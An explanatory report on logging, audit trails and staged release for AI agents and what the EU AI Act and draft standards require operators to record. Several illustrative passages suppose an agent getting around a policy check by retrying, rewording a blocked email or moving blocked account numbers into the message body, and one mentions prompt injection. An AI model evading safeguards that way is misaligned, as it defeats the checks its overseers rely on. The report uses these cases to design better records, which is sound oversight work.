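# Audit trails, logging and staged release of AI systems, and how far they support legal compliance

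## What logs, audit trails and staged releases are

An audit trail for an AI system is a time-ordered record of what the system did and what people decided about it. Its operator keeps it so that someone who was not there can later work out what happened and who authorised it. Staged release means giving a new version of a system to a few users first, and to everyone else only after checks. Both are long-standing software engineering practices that now also matter legally, because the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires some AI systems to record events automatically and to undergo an assessment before anyone sells or uses them.

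### One email and three questions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a company's office that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information not meant for outsiders. An engineer at the company might want to know what failed, the customer whose details were in the email might want to know who approved it, and a regulator might want to know whether the system was operating as the company had declared. A record that answers one of these questions may be useless for answering the others.

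An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. To send an email, for example, the model produces a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and the tool's arguments (the recipient, the text, perhaps an attachment). Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result so that the model can choose its next step. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and also records what happened during the run. The program that carries out an action therefore usually also writes the only record of it.

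The engineer starts from the log, a time-ordered record of events that software writes automatically. An event is one thing that happened in or to the system, such as a tool call, an approval or a change of version. An entry for the email might look like this (the values are invented):

```
2026-11-12 15:40:07  agent=office-agent 2.4  tool=send_email
to=lee@example.net  attachment=summary.pdf  result=delivered
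```

A log's usefulness depends heavily on what each entry contains. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a database, where the log records the call but not the query or the data returned. The engineer then knows that the agent looked something up but can't tell what. Missing entries are just as harmful. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent reworded the text, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log records only the final send, nobody can tell whether the email went through on the first attempt or the agent got around the policy by retrying.

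The version number in the entry covers more than the model, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions, tools or safety filters. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) therefore want operators to version prompts, tool descriptions and safety policies too, so that each change is recorded with a time and a responsible person. If the company had edited the agent's instructions the evening before the email went out, the engineer may want to know that first.

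A log used for debugging can be fairly informal. The engineer may filter it, overwrite it after a week or correct a field that a faulty script filled in wrongly, because the people who write the log, not the customer, are the ones who read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes this point about current monitoring tools for agents, which help cooperative operators find faults and assume that one party both produces and reads the data.

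The customer needs an audit trail, which contains the log plus the decisions and approvals. Ojewale and colleagues list approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose) and attestations (signed statements, for instance that an evaluation is complete). Each is recorded with the name of the person who made it, the reason and the scope. "Who approved it?" is at least two questions, because one employee may have clicked a button to release this email, and months earlier a manager may have decided that the agent could send emails to outsiders at all. A debugging log might contain the click but would rarely contain the manager's decision, which is more likely to be in a ticket or an email thread.

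Responsibility can also run through several pieces of software. Nian and colleagues describe one agent delegating a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. A log of only the last call identifies the program that fetched the data but not the agent that started the task. They call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to settle such matters. Auditing means reconstructing what happened from that evidence. Both serve accountability, by which they mean that an auditor can establish whether the agent kept to the policy and, if it did not, who was responsible.

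An audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. A change of instructions at six in the evening followed by a bad email the next afternoon suggests a link, but the engineer has to do further work to establish it, such as re-running the task with the old instructions.

The regulator also needs to know what the company had declared, which no log can show. This is in the compliance file, where the company describes the system, its intended use, its tests and its controls, and argues that it meets the law's requirements. People write most of this file, and they do so at particular moments. The same is true of model cards, the short public descriptions that developers publish with a model, which Ojewale and colleagues describe as snapshots. If the company states in the file that a person reviews every email to an outsider, the regulator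 has to compare that statement with the audit trail. As Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

### Fingerprints and signatures

The customer and the regulator, much more than the engineer, worry that someone at the company might have altered the record after the complaint came in. Hashes and digital signatures are the basic tools for detecting such changes.

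A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data, whether one word or a year of correspondence, into a short string of fixed length, its hash or fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and a small change in the data gives a very different one. A toy version fits on the back of an envelope. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and start from zero. For each letter of a word, add the letter's number, multiply by 37 and keep only the last three digits. The recipient's name, "lee", goes like this:

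| Letter | Add | Multiply by 37 | Keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l (12) | 0 + 12 = 12 | 444 | 444 |
| e (5) | 444 + 5 = 449 | 16,613 | 613 |
| e (5) | 613 + 5 = 618 | 22,866 | 866 |

The fingerprint of "lee" is 866, and that of "leo" is 236. Someone who wrote down 866 on the day of the email can later tell that the name in the entry has changed, even without a copy of the entry.

The toy is far too weak for real use. It has only a thousand possible fingerprints, and "obi" also comes out at 866, so a forger could replace Lee with Obi and the check would still pass. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256 in their software, a standard function with 2^256 possible fingerprints, designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs that share one. But even with a perfect hash function, the comparison works only if the person who edits the entry can't also edit the note of its fingerprint.

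Unlike a fingerprint, a digital signature carries information about who made it. The signer has two keys, which are in effect numbers. The private key stays secret and makes signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the company's public key is the pair 3 and 1081, and its private key is 675. To sign the fingerprint 866, the company multiplies 675 copies of 866 together, divides by 1081 and keeps the remainder, 44, as the signature. To check it, anyone can calculate 44 × 44 × 44 = 85,184, divide by 1081 and find a remainder of 866, which matches the fingerprint of "lee". If someone has changed the name to "leo", the fingerprint is 236 and the check fails.

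(The secrecy of the private key depends on the prime factors of 1081. They are 23 and 47, and anyone who finds them can calculate 675. Real keys use primes of several hundred digits, and no publicly known method can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time.)

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this entry. If the harness falsely records that a person approved the email and then signs the entry, the signature is still valid. Dai and colleagues likewise say that any seal a harness puts on its own record shows that the record has not changed since the harness wrote it, not that the record is true. A company that holds its own private key can also rewrite an entry and sign the new text, which is why practical systems link entries together and store fingerprints with outsiders.

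A signature also does not reveal a missing entry. Integrity means that entries have not changed since they were recorded, and completeness means that the record contains every event it should. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose recorder uses hashes throughout, explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They protect the events that reach the recorder but do not promise that all events reach it. If the agent sent a second email by a route that the harness does not log, every hash and signature in the trail would still be valid.

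### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users or uses, checks how it performed, and then either increases the share or returns to the previous version (a rollback). The company in the example might first run version 2.5 of its agent on real requests without letting it send anything (a shadow deployment). It might then have version 2.5 handle one request in a hundred while 2.4 handles the rest (a canary release), and then switch departments over one at a time. Staged release is meant to limit how many people a fault can affect before someone notices it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts staged deployment among the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

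Staged release depends on logging because the company decides whether to widen the release mostly from recorded events, such as how many emails the policy check blocked, how many drafts employees rejected and how many recipients complained. If the log leaves out blocked attempts, a version that keeps trying to send emails it shouldn't will look no worse than one that never tries, and the company will widen the release on bad evidence.

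An audit trail also has to record the staged release, because each change of version, or of the share of users who receive it, is an event. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank that releases a mortgage assistant to a subset of its web and mobile users. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a product that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable. The bank has to find out which version answered that customer, with which settings, and who approved the release to that group. During a staged release, the date alone won't identify the version, because two versions are running at once. The entry for each interaction therefore needs a version number, and the trail needs an entry for every widening and every rollback. An auditor can then tell whether the bad advice came during a limited pilot or after full release, and whether the assistant was still within its approved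 scope.

### Evidence and compliance

Compliance is a legal judgment that a person or organisation had a duty and met it, so it matters who has the duty. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells the email agent is its provider, and the company whose office runs it is the deployer. A company that builds the agent for its own office is normally both.

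The Act's heaviest duties attach to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, and the rules for AI systems apply to them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk under product law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including the administration of justice and access to education. An agent that decides which applicants a university admits and emails them the result would probably be high-risk, while one that handles ordinary office correspondence probably would not.

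Whether the agent is high-risk therefore depends largely on what the provider intends it for, which is a difficult test to apply to an agent that can do almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether authorities may look past the provider's stated intention to the actual use. They report that draft guidelines, which the European Commission put out for consultation in May 2026, are fairly strict. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses consistently across its instructions, contracts and terms of service, and a bare disclaimer is not enough where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Some duties under the Act, such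 as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, also apply to systems outside the high-risk class. Data protection law would also apply to the email, whatever the agent's risk class.

Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate whether it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an independent assessment body must take part. The national regulator, called a market surveillance authority, can later examine the system and reach a different conclusion, and a dispute may go to court.

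Logs, hashes and signatures inform these judgments but do not replace them. Even if the company's trail is complete and unaltered, and shows that an employee's account approved the email seconds before it was sent, the employee may have clicked without reading, so the trail does not settle whether there was real human oversight. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a well-supported finding that an agent followed a stated policy does not by itself decide legal compliance or liability. The policy may require less than the law does. A sound record can also count against the company that kept it, for example if it shows that the agent sent personal data to a stranger with a manager's approval.

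*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations must preserve when they act on an unsettled claim, requires the resulting decision to include an explicit statement of what its record does not establish. For the approved email, that statement would have to cover what the employee understood when clicking and whether the agent sent anything else by a route the harness does not log.

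## Finding out what the law requires to be recorded

The AI Act gives operators less guidance on what to log than they might expect. Its recording duties are short, scattered over several articles, and divided between the provider and the deployer. A hiring system illustrates most of them. Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads job applications, scores them and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off, and an employer uses it to find a warehouse supervisor. The firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The system is high-risk because Annex III includes systems intended for recruitment, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

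Anyone checking the wording needs a text from after July 2026, when the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current articles. The amendment postponed the recording duties and allowed the Commission to narrow them for some products, but it did not change their wording, so the older text on the European Commission's web page *Article 12* still matches the new version.

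### What the system must be able to record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider, and it requires only that the system be able to log. Whether the employer may switch logging off depends mainly on Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider who wants logs to be kept should therefore state in the instructions that logging must stay on.

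The logging has to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. For this, it must be able to capture events relevant to:

- situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose);
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider reviews experience from actual use to find out whether the system needs correcting;
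- the deployer's own monitoring of the system while it runs.

A sudden fall in the share of women scoring above the hiring agent's cut-off would be relevant to risk, because discrimination concerns fundamental rights. A few months of scores, and the cases in which recruiters overruled them, would help the software firm with its post-market monitoring.

Article 12 has a concrete list for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a station with a watchlist. Its log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. (Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must normally confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national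 law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.)

Even this list leaves gaps. It covers input data only where the search found a match, so a minimum log won't help anyone find people the system missed. It also requires the verifiers' names but not their conclusions.

For every other high-risk system, including the hiring agent, Article 12 prescribes no fields, no file format and no protection against later changes. A provider could arguably comply with a text file that any of its engineers can edit. Article 15 requires cybersecurity against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs, and an engineer with permission to edit them is not an unauthorised third party.

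Some vagueness is hard to avoid in an article that has to cover hiring software, exam marking and parts of medical devices. But lawmakers can be more specific, as they are in Swiss data protection rules. According to guidance from the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC), any log those rules require must identify the person who processed the data, the form, date and time of the processing, and any recipient. The operator must keep the log for at least a year, separately from the system that processes the data.

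Article 12 also covers only what software records automatically, whereas an audit trail includes decisions and approvals too. Other provisions of the Act cover some of these. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, including record-keeping procedures and a description of who is responsible for what. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These provisions apply to the provider, so they wouldn't produce a record of the employer's decision to let the agent reject people without human review.

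### Who keeps the logs and who can ask for them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, in each case only for logs under their control. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

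Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An authority that examines the hiring agent in its third year may therefore find a full description of the agent but no log of the hiring round it wants to check.

The Act does not define control. Presumably the software firm controls the logs if the agent runs on its servers, and the employer does if it installs the agent on its own machines. If the firm hosts the agent but lets the employer download the log, both probably have logs to keep. An employer with no copy and no contractual right to one has little or nothing to keep under Article 26(6), and depends on the firm's goodwill when an applicant complains. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret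 the logs.

Another company may also hold part of the record, for example if the agent sends each application to a language model on that company's servers. Article 25(4) requires the provider and such a supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider can use that agreement to secure the model's version history and request records, which it may not be able to get otherwise.

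Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and to inform the provider where relevant. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the agent. Serious incidents require further reports. But the article doesn't require the employer to record what it checked or when. An employer that reviewed the scores every Friday and kept no notes may have complied but would have trouble proving it.

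These roles can also change. Under Article 25(1), a company that modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the employer told its general office agent to rank the applicants instead of buying a hiring agent, it would probably have to ensure that the agent can produce logs, as well as keep them. The original provider wouldn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

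Authorities get access to the logs mainly through the provider. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and the authority can ask the representative instead. Deployers have a vaguer duty under Article 26(12) to cooperate with any action the authorities take concerning the system. None of these provisions lets the rejected applicant see the log, though data protection law may.

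### When the duties begin

The hiring agent is an Annex III system, so its recording duties start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for AI in regulated products. In the amending regulation, the European Union says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

Under Article 111, if the software firm puts its agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the agent's design changes significantly on or after that date. A hiring agent that never changes could in principle run for years without any logging duty under the Act, though few software firms leave an agent unchanged for that long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

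The requirements for regulated products are less settled. The amendment added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties. It may limit those in Articles 12 and 19, among others, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Cars and aircraft fall under separate legislation, and Article 12 does not apply to them directly.

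### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the high-risk requirements. A provider who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that an authority must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. The presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. Providers may take another approach, but Annex IV then requires them to describe in detail how they met the requirements.

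*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the two drafts that deal with logging as layers. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical specification, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and maps its content to the AI Act. Only that mapping can lead to a presumption of conformity, so following the international standard alone would not be enough.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1, gives a usable definition of traceability. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. For the hiring agent, the logs would have to show that the approved version did the scoring and that the employer used it on job applicants, not to choose which current employees to dismiss, for example. The definition doesn't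 require an explanation of why one applicant scored 41 and another 78. It also doesn't cover who decided to reject an applicant, which is what the applicant would most like to find out.

How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The draft requires the provider to check each hazardous situation it has identified against a list of characteristics, each of which adds requirements. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure the logs are kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months. For example, a bias against older applicants may become visible only after several hiring rounds, when other people have already filled the jobs.

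The draft sorts the events to log by purpose, broadly as Article 12 does. There are groups for:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations;
- events that point to a substantial modification;
- events for post-market monitoring;
- events that help the deployer to monitor the system;
- the special items for remote biometric identification.

The table of contents for the German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) also lists a summary table of events and a clause on continually reassessing what to log.

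CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. If a recruiter was supposed to approve a batch of rejections and no approval arrived, that absence can be an event. This is useful for agents, where a skipped check may matter more than anything the agent did. The draft's general examples of events are sensor readings, processor load, changes in accuracy and security status, which are rather remote from agents. A provider would have to work out alone that a tool call also counts as an event.

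CEN's draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a firm that only hashes its log entries can't claim integrity in that sense.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, describes log entries that can include a timestamp, a source identifier (which component or person produced the entry), a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for logging into three families: operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers signs of bias, attacks, inputs outside the system's domain and model drift, the gradual change in a model's performance. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, also lists failed operations, retries and escalations as information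 to log. An agent that rewords a blocked email until it gets through would leave traces in such a log.

Still, the ISO/IEC draft leaves most choices to the organisation. It requires the organisation to choose which events to log based on risk, and its introduction says developers can't fully know what matters until the system is running. It recommends timestamps and requires any that are present to be as accurate as the event and the system's purpose require. The organisation must also identify what protection the logs need, but the draft's general requirements don't prescribe a hash chain or any other particular mechanism.

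The organisation must explain its choices in the technical documentation, which has to justify the criteria for selecting events, specify the structure of the log data, and state how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. The software firm would have to decide, before an auditor asks, whether its agent stops sending rejections when it can no longer log them. These requirements may be the most valuable part of the draft, because a bad logging design is much easier to criticise once its author has to defend it in writing.

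Neither draft gives a presumption of conformity yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while prEN 18229-1 had only reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), dates that stage from 28 May to 27 July 2026. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If both dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months between publication and the start of their duties, and part of that may pass before the Official Journal cites the standards.

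Under Article 40, the presumption will also be limited to the requirements on the system itself, including Article 12, and will not extend to the duties to keep logs in Articles 19 and 26. If an employer deleted a hiring agent's logs after a month, the presumption would not cover the deletion, even if the agent's logging function fully followed the standard.

### How older American rules protect records

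Two American rules from well before the current AI boom are examples of laws that specify the properties of a record. Both use "audit trail" to mean a history of changes to a record, which is narrower than the meaning used in this report.

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve business records. Firms must often keep these records, which include many of their communications, for three or six years. The rule long required firms that kept the records electronically to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the Commission added the alternative of a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every modification and deletion, identifies who made each one where applicable, and retains enough information to re-create the original record.

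If a clerk tries to change "lee" to "leo" in a stored email, unalterable storage blocks the edit. The alternative system allows the edit but keeps the old name and records who changed it and when. The rule also requires the firm's system to verify automatically that its storage processes are complete and accurate. That check would not catch a message sent from a private phone, because the message would be outside the system.

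In 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration issued Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records that the agency's other rules require, such as those from drug manufacturing or clinical trials. Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself.

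Part 11 is also stricter about approvals. A signed electronic record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. A click on "approve" in the hiring system would not meet this requirement if the log contained only an account number and a time. Part 11 is somewhat less strict in practice, because the agency announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing some parts, including the audit-trail requirement. The agency's other record-keeping rules continued to apply.

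Both rules specify how to preserve a record and largely leave other provisions to determine which records must exist. Article 12 of the AI Act instead sets out the purposes for which events must be recorded, without specifying any properties of the record itself. Article 12 allows a provider to use the conditions in Rule 17a-4 as a specification for its log storage. This would not give the provider a presumption of conformity, but it would let the provider answer concretely if an authority asked who could have changed the log.

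Recent state laws on AI in the United States mostly concern notice, discrimination and disclosure, and rarely address logging. California comes closest to a recording duty for hiring. Under employment regulations in effect since 1 October 2025, employers must keep automated-decision system data, including inputs and results, for four years. Illinois has required employers since 1 January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment, but the statute itself contains no logging duty. The Texas AI law that took effect on the same day has none either, but the state's attorney general can demand a description of a system's inputs, outputs, performance measures and monitoring during an investigation. A company without records would struggle to provide one.

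### The duties in one hiring round

Suppose the hiring agent runs on the software firm's servers and the employer downloads a copy of the log every week, so both have logs under their control. It is early 2028, and the Act's duties for Annex III systems apply in full.

| Event | Where the duty comes from | Who must keep a record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent scores an application | Article 12, for the deployer's monitoring | Firm and employer, at least six months |
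| An alert reports that the share of women above the cut-off has halved | Article 12, for identifying risks | Firm and employer, at least six months |
| A recruiter overrules a score in the system | Article 12, for monitoring by both parties | Firm and employer, at least six months |
| The firm changes the agent's scoring instructions | Article 12, as a possible substantial modification; Annex IV, as a relevant change | Firm and employer keep the log entry; the firm also keeps a description for ten years |
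| The firm tests the agent before release | Annex IV, with dated and signed reports | Firm, ten years |
| The employer tells applicants that it is using the agent | Article 26(11) requires the notice | No express duty to record it |
| The employer suspends the agent and informs the authority | Article 26(5) requires both steps | No express duty to record them |
| A manager allows the agent to send rejections without review | No express recording duty | Nobody |

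The Act contains no such list. The first four rows are one interpretation of Article 12's purposes, and another provider could defend a different selection, such as logging scores in batches instead of one by one. The ten-year periods start from the agent's release, not the event.

The employer should record the events in the last three rows anyway. Without a copy of the notice and the date it was sent, the employer can't easily show that applicants received one. And unless the log records who decided to let a machine reject applicants, it won't contain the answer if a rejected applicant asks.

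## Deciding what to record about an agent's run

Article 12 leaves the choice of events and fields almost entirely to the provider. A single email can involve a dozen model responses, several database queries, a policy check and an approval, and the harness could log each of them in one line, in full or not at all. Starting from the rules that someone will later want to check the run against works better than logging everything, which is expensive, fills the log with personal data and still misses whatever nobody programmed the software to capture.

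### Which events

Nian and colleagues call a rule structural if software can check it against the record. An example is a rule that an agent must get the user's approval before using a certain tool. The check may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough to decide. The researchers prove that if any field a rule needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

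Suppose the office agent may email outsiders only after a person has approved the exact text. To check this, an auditor needs the recipient, the text the person approved, the text the agent sent, and the times of approval and sending. If the log records who approved each email and when, but not the approved text, the operator can't show that anyone approved the version that went out, even with 50,000 entries. Nobody can reliably add the missing text afterwards. The operator should therefore write down the rules and list the fields each one needs before designing the log.

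The rules also narrow down the events. Nian and colleagues would record tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, but not every internal state of the model. Blocked attempts, retries and fallbacks belong in the log too, although they find that current tools rarely represent these as distinct phases. Lawyers seem to notice such gaps. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed technical documentation against the AI Act, and the main weakness under Article 12 was a frequent failure to log the system's intermediate decision-making steps. (That finding is a language model's summary of the experts' comments, so it is fairly weak evidence.)

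If the log contains no approval for an email, either the harness never requested one or it did and failed to record the answer. Separate entries for "approval requested" and "approval received" would help to distinguish the two cases, though Nian and colleagues regard telling them apart as an open problem. Tool calls also benefit from separate entries. If the harness writes one entry before it sends the email and another afterwards, a crash in between leaves a record of the attempt without a result, instead of no record.

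To test a draft design, an operator can use the five dimensions of auditability that Nian and colleagues propose:

- action recoverability, whether the record contains enough to reconstruct each action;
- lifecycle coverage, whether it includes the surrounding phases, such as retries and approvals;
- policy checkability, whether an auditor can decide from it if the agent kept to the rules;
- responsibility attribution, whether it identifies the whole chain from the user to the outside service;
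- evidence integrity, whether anyone could have changed it unnoticed.

Any of the five dimensions can fail while the other four hold. The choice of events and fields largely determines the first four, but integrity needs separate protection.

### Which fields

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built stores eight fields for each action:

| Field | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
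| Policy evaluation | The rules that software checked, their version and the verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the approval screen showed |
| Execution | The command that actually ran, with its exact parameters |
| Effects | What changed, or the response or error that came back |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment |
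| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software, tools and add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and how much authority it passed on |

For the email in the first example, a record with these fields might look like this. The values are invented, and # marks a shortened fingerprint.

```
event 1042   run=r-77   2026-11-12T15:40:07Z   user=j.marsh   retry_of=1039

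intent      send_email to=lee@example.net attachment=summary.pdf body=#41c9
policy      rule=external-email version=12 verdict=ask a person
approval    by=m.okafor decision=approve at=15:39:58Z shown=recipient,body
execution   smtp_send to=lee@example.net attachment=#7be0 body=#41c9
effects     mail server accepted the message, id=9c41
context     customer record 3316 (#a07e), output of event 1035, live
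code        office-agent 2.4 (#5d10), send_email wrapper (#c2b8)
delegation  from=support-agent parent=#e91b scope=answer enquiries
```

Unlike the one-line entry for the same email, this record shows what may have gone wrong. The approval screen showed Okafor the recipient and the body but not the attachment, so if the confidential information was in summary.pdf, the approval didn't cover it.

The intent and execution fields usually hold the same information, as they appear to here, but they differ when the software between the model and the tool changes something. If the model proposed an email to "Lee" and the software picked the wrong Lee from the address book, only a record with both fields would show where the mistake happened. The effects field should contain the observable outcome, not the agent's own description of it. Here, that outcome is that the mail server accepted the message,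 which does not establish that the message was "delivered", the word used in the short entry.

The context field is important when an agent reads text from strangers, because a document can contain hidden instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. If the log includes a fingerprint of each document the agent read, an investigator can find out which documents preceded the harmful action and whether other runs read them too.

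Most logs record approvals in too little detail. A verification standard from the software security organisation OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log can type a name into it.

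Even the name of the person overseeing a system can be hard to record. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI systems, partly to comply with Article 12. The firm could then trace errors that customers reported, but its log identified only the customer's organisation, not the person overseeing the system. Fixing this would have required changes to how users log in and might have raised privacy objections. The Act expressly requires the names of verifiers only for remote biometric identification, but without names an operator cannot tell who approved an action.

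The eight fields have no obvious place to record who started the task, as opposed to who approved a step, so the example includes a user in its first line.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the debatable choice to leave this text out and record only the action the model proposed.

An investigator would often want the agent's reasoning. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email because the attachment contained account numbers, and the agent then pasted the numbers into the body of a second email. The tool calls would look the same whether the model misunderstood the block or was trying to get around it. Reasoning such as "the filter only checks attachments" would point strongly to the second, and the company could search for the same idea in other runs.

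Bindschaedler and colleagues object that reasoning text varies between model providers and versions, so an auditor can't rely on its form or even its presence. The text also raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. In hiring, the privacy harm could be serious. If a model's reasoning about a career gap includes a guess about the applicant's health, that guess is sensitive personal data even if it didn't affect the score, and the log would keep it for months.

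The text may also misstate why the model acted. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that explanations can make a system easier to audit, but that unfaithful ones can lead people to trust it too much. A fluent paragraph about why Lee was entitled to the information might persuade an investigator that the agent had checked, but only a database query in the log would be evidence of a check.

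Reasoning is therefore useful for finding leads, but it is weak evidence and can't replace any of the eight fields. If the contract allows it, an operator could keep the reasoning for high-stakes actions in a separate store that few people can open, and put only its hash in the main record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest this arrangement for sensitive content in general, with hashes and redacted summaries in the trail that point to fuller logs elsewhere.

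### Where to capture them

Software can record an agent's actions in the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system underneath.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | The model's proposals, retries, approvals, document searches and local tools | Whatever a tool does by itself, such as a script that sends a second email |
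| Gateway | The arguments, policy decision and result of every call that passes through it | Calls that take another route, local planning and searches, and often the agent that started the task |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, whether or not the harness logs them | The purpose of an action, who approved it, and what happens on other companies' servers |

The harness has the most context, so it is the natural place to fill in the eight fields. But an investigator may suspect the harness itself. A bug that makes it skip the policy check may also leave no sign of the omission in the record.

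A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call before it takes effect, so it can block calls as well as record them. Nian and colleagues report tests of one called Aegis, which works with 14 agent frameworks and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set before they had any effect, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. The tests show that recording calls at a gateway is practical, but not how well Aegis would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

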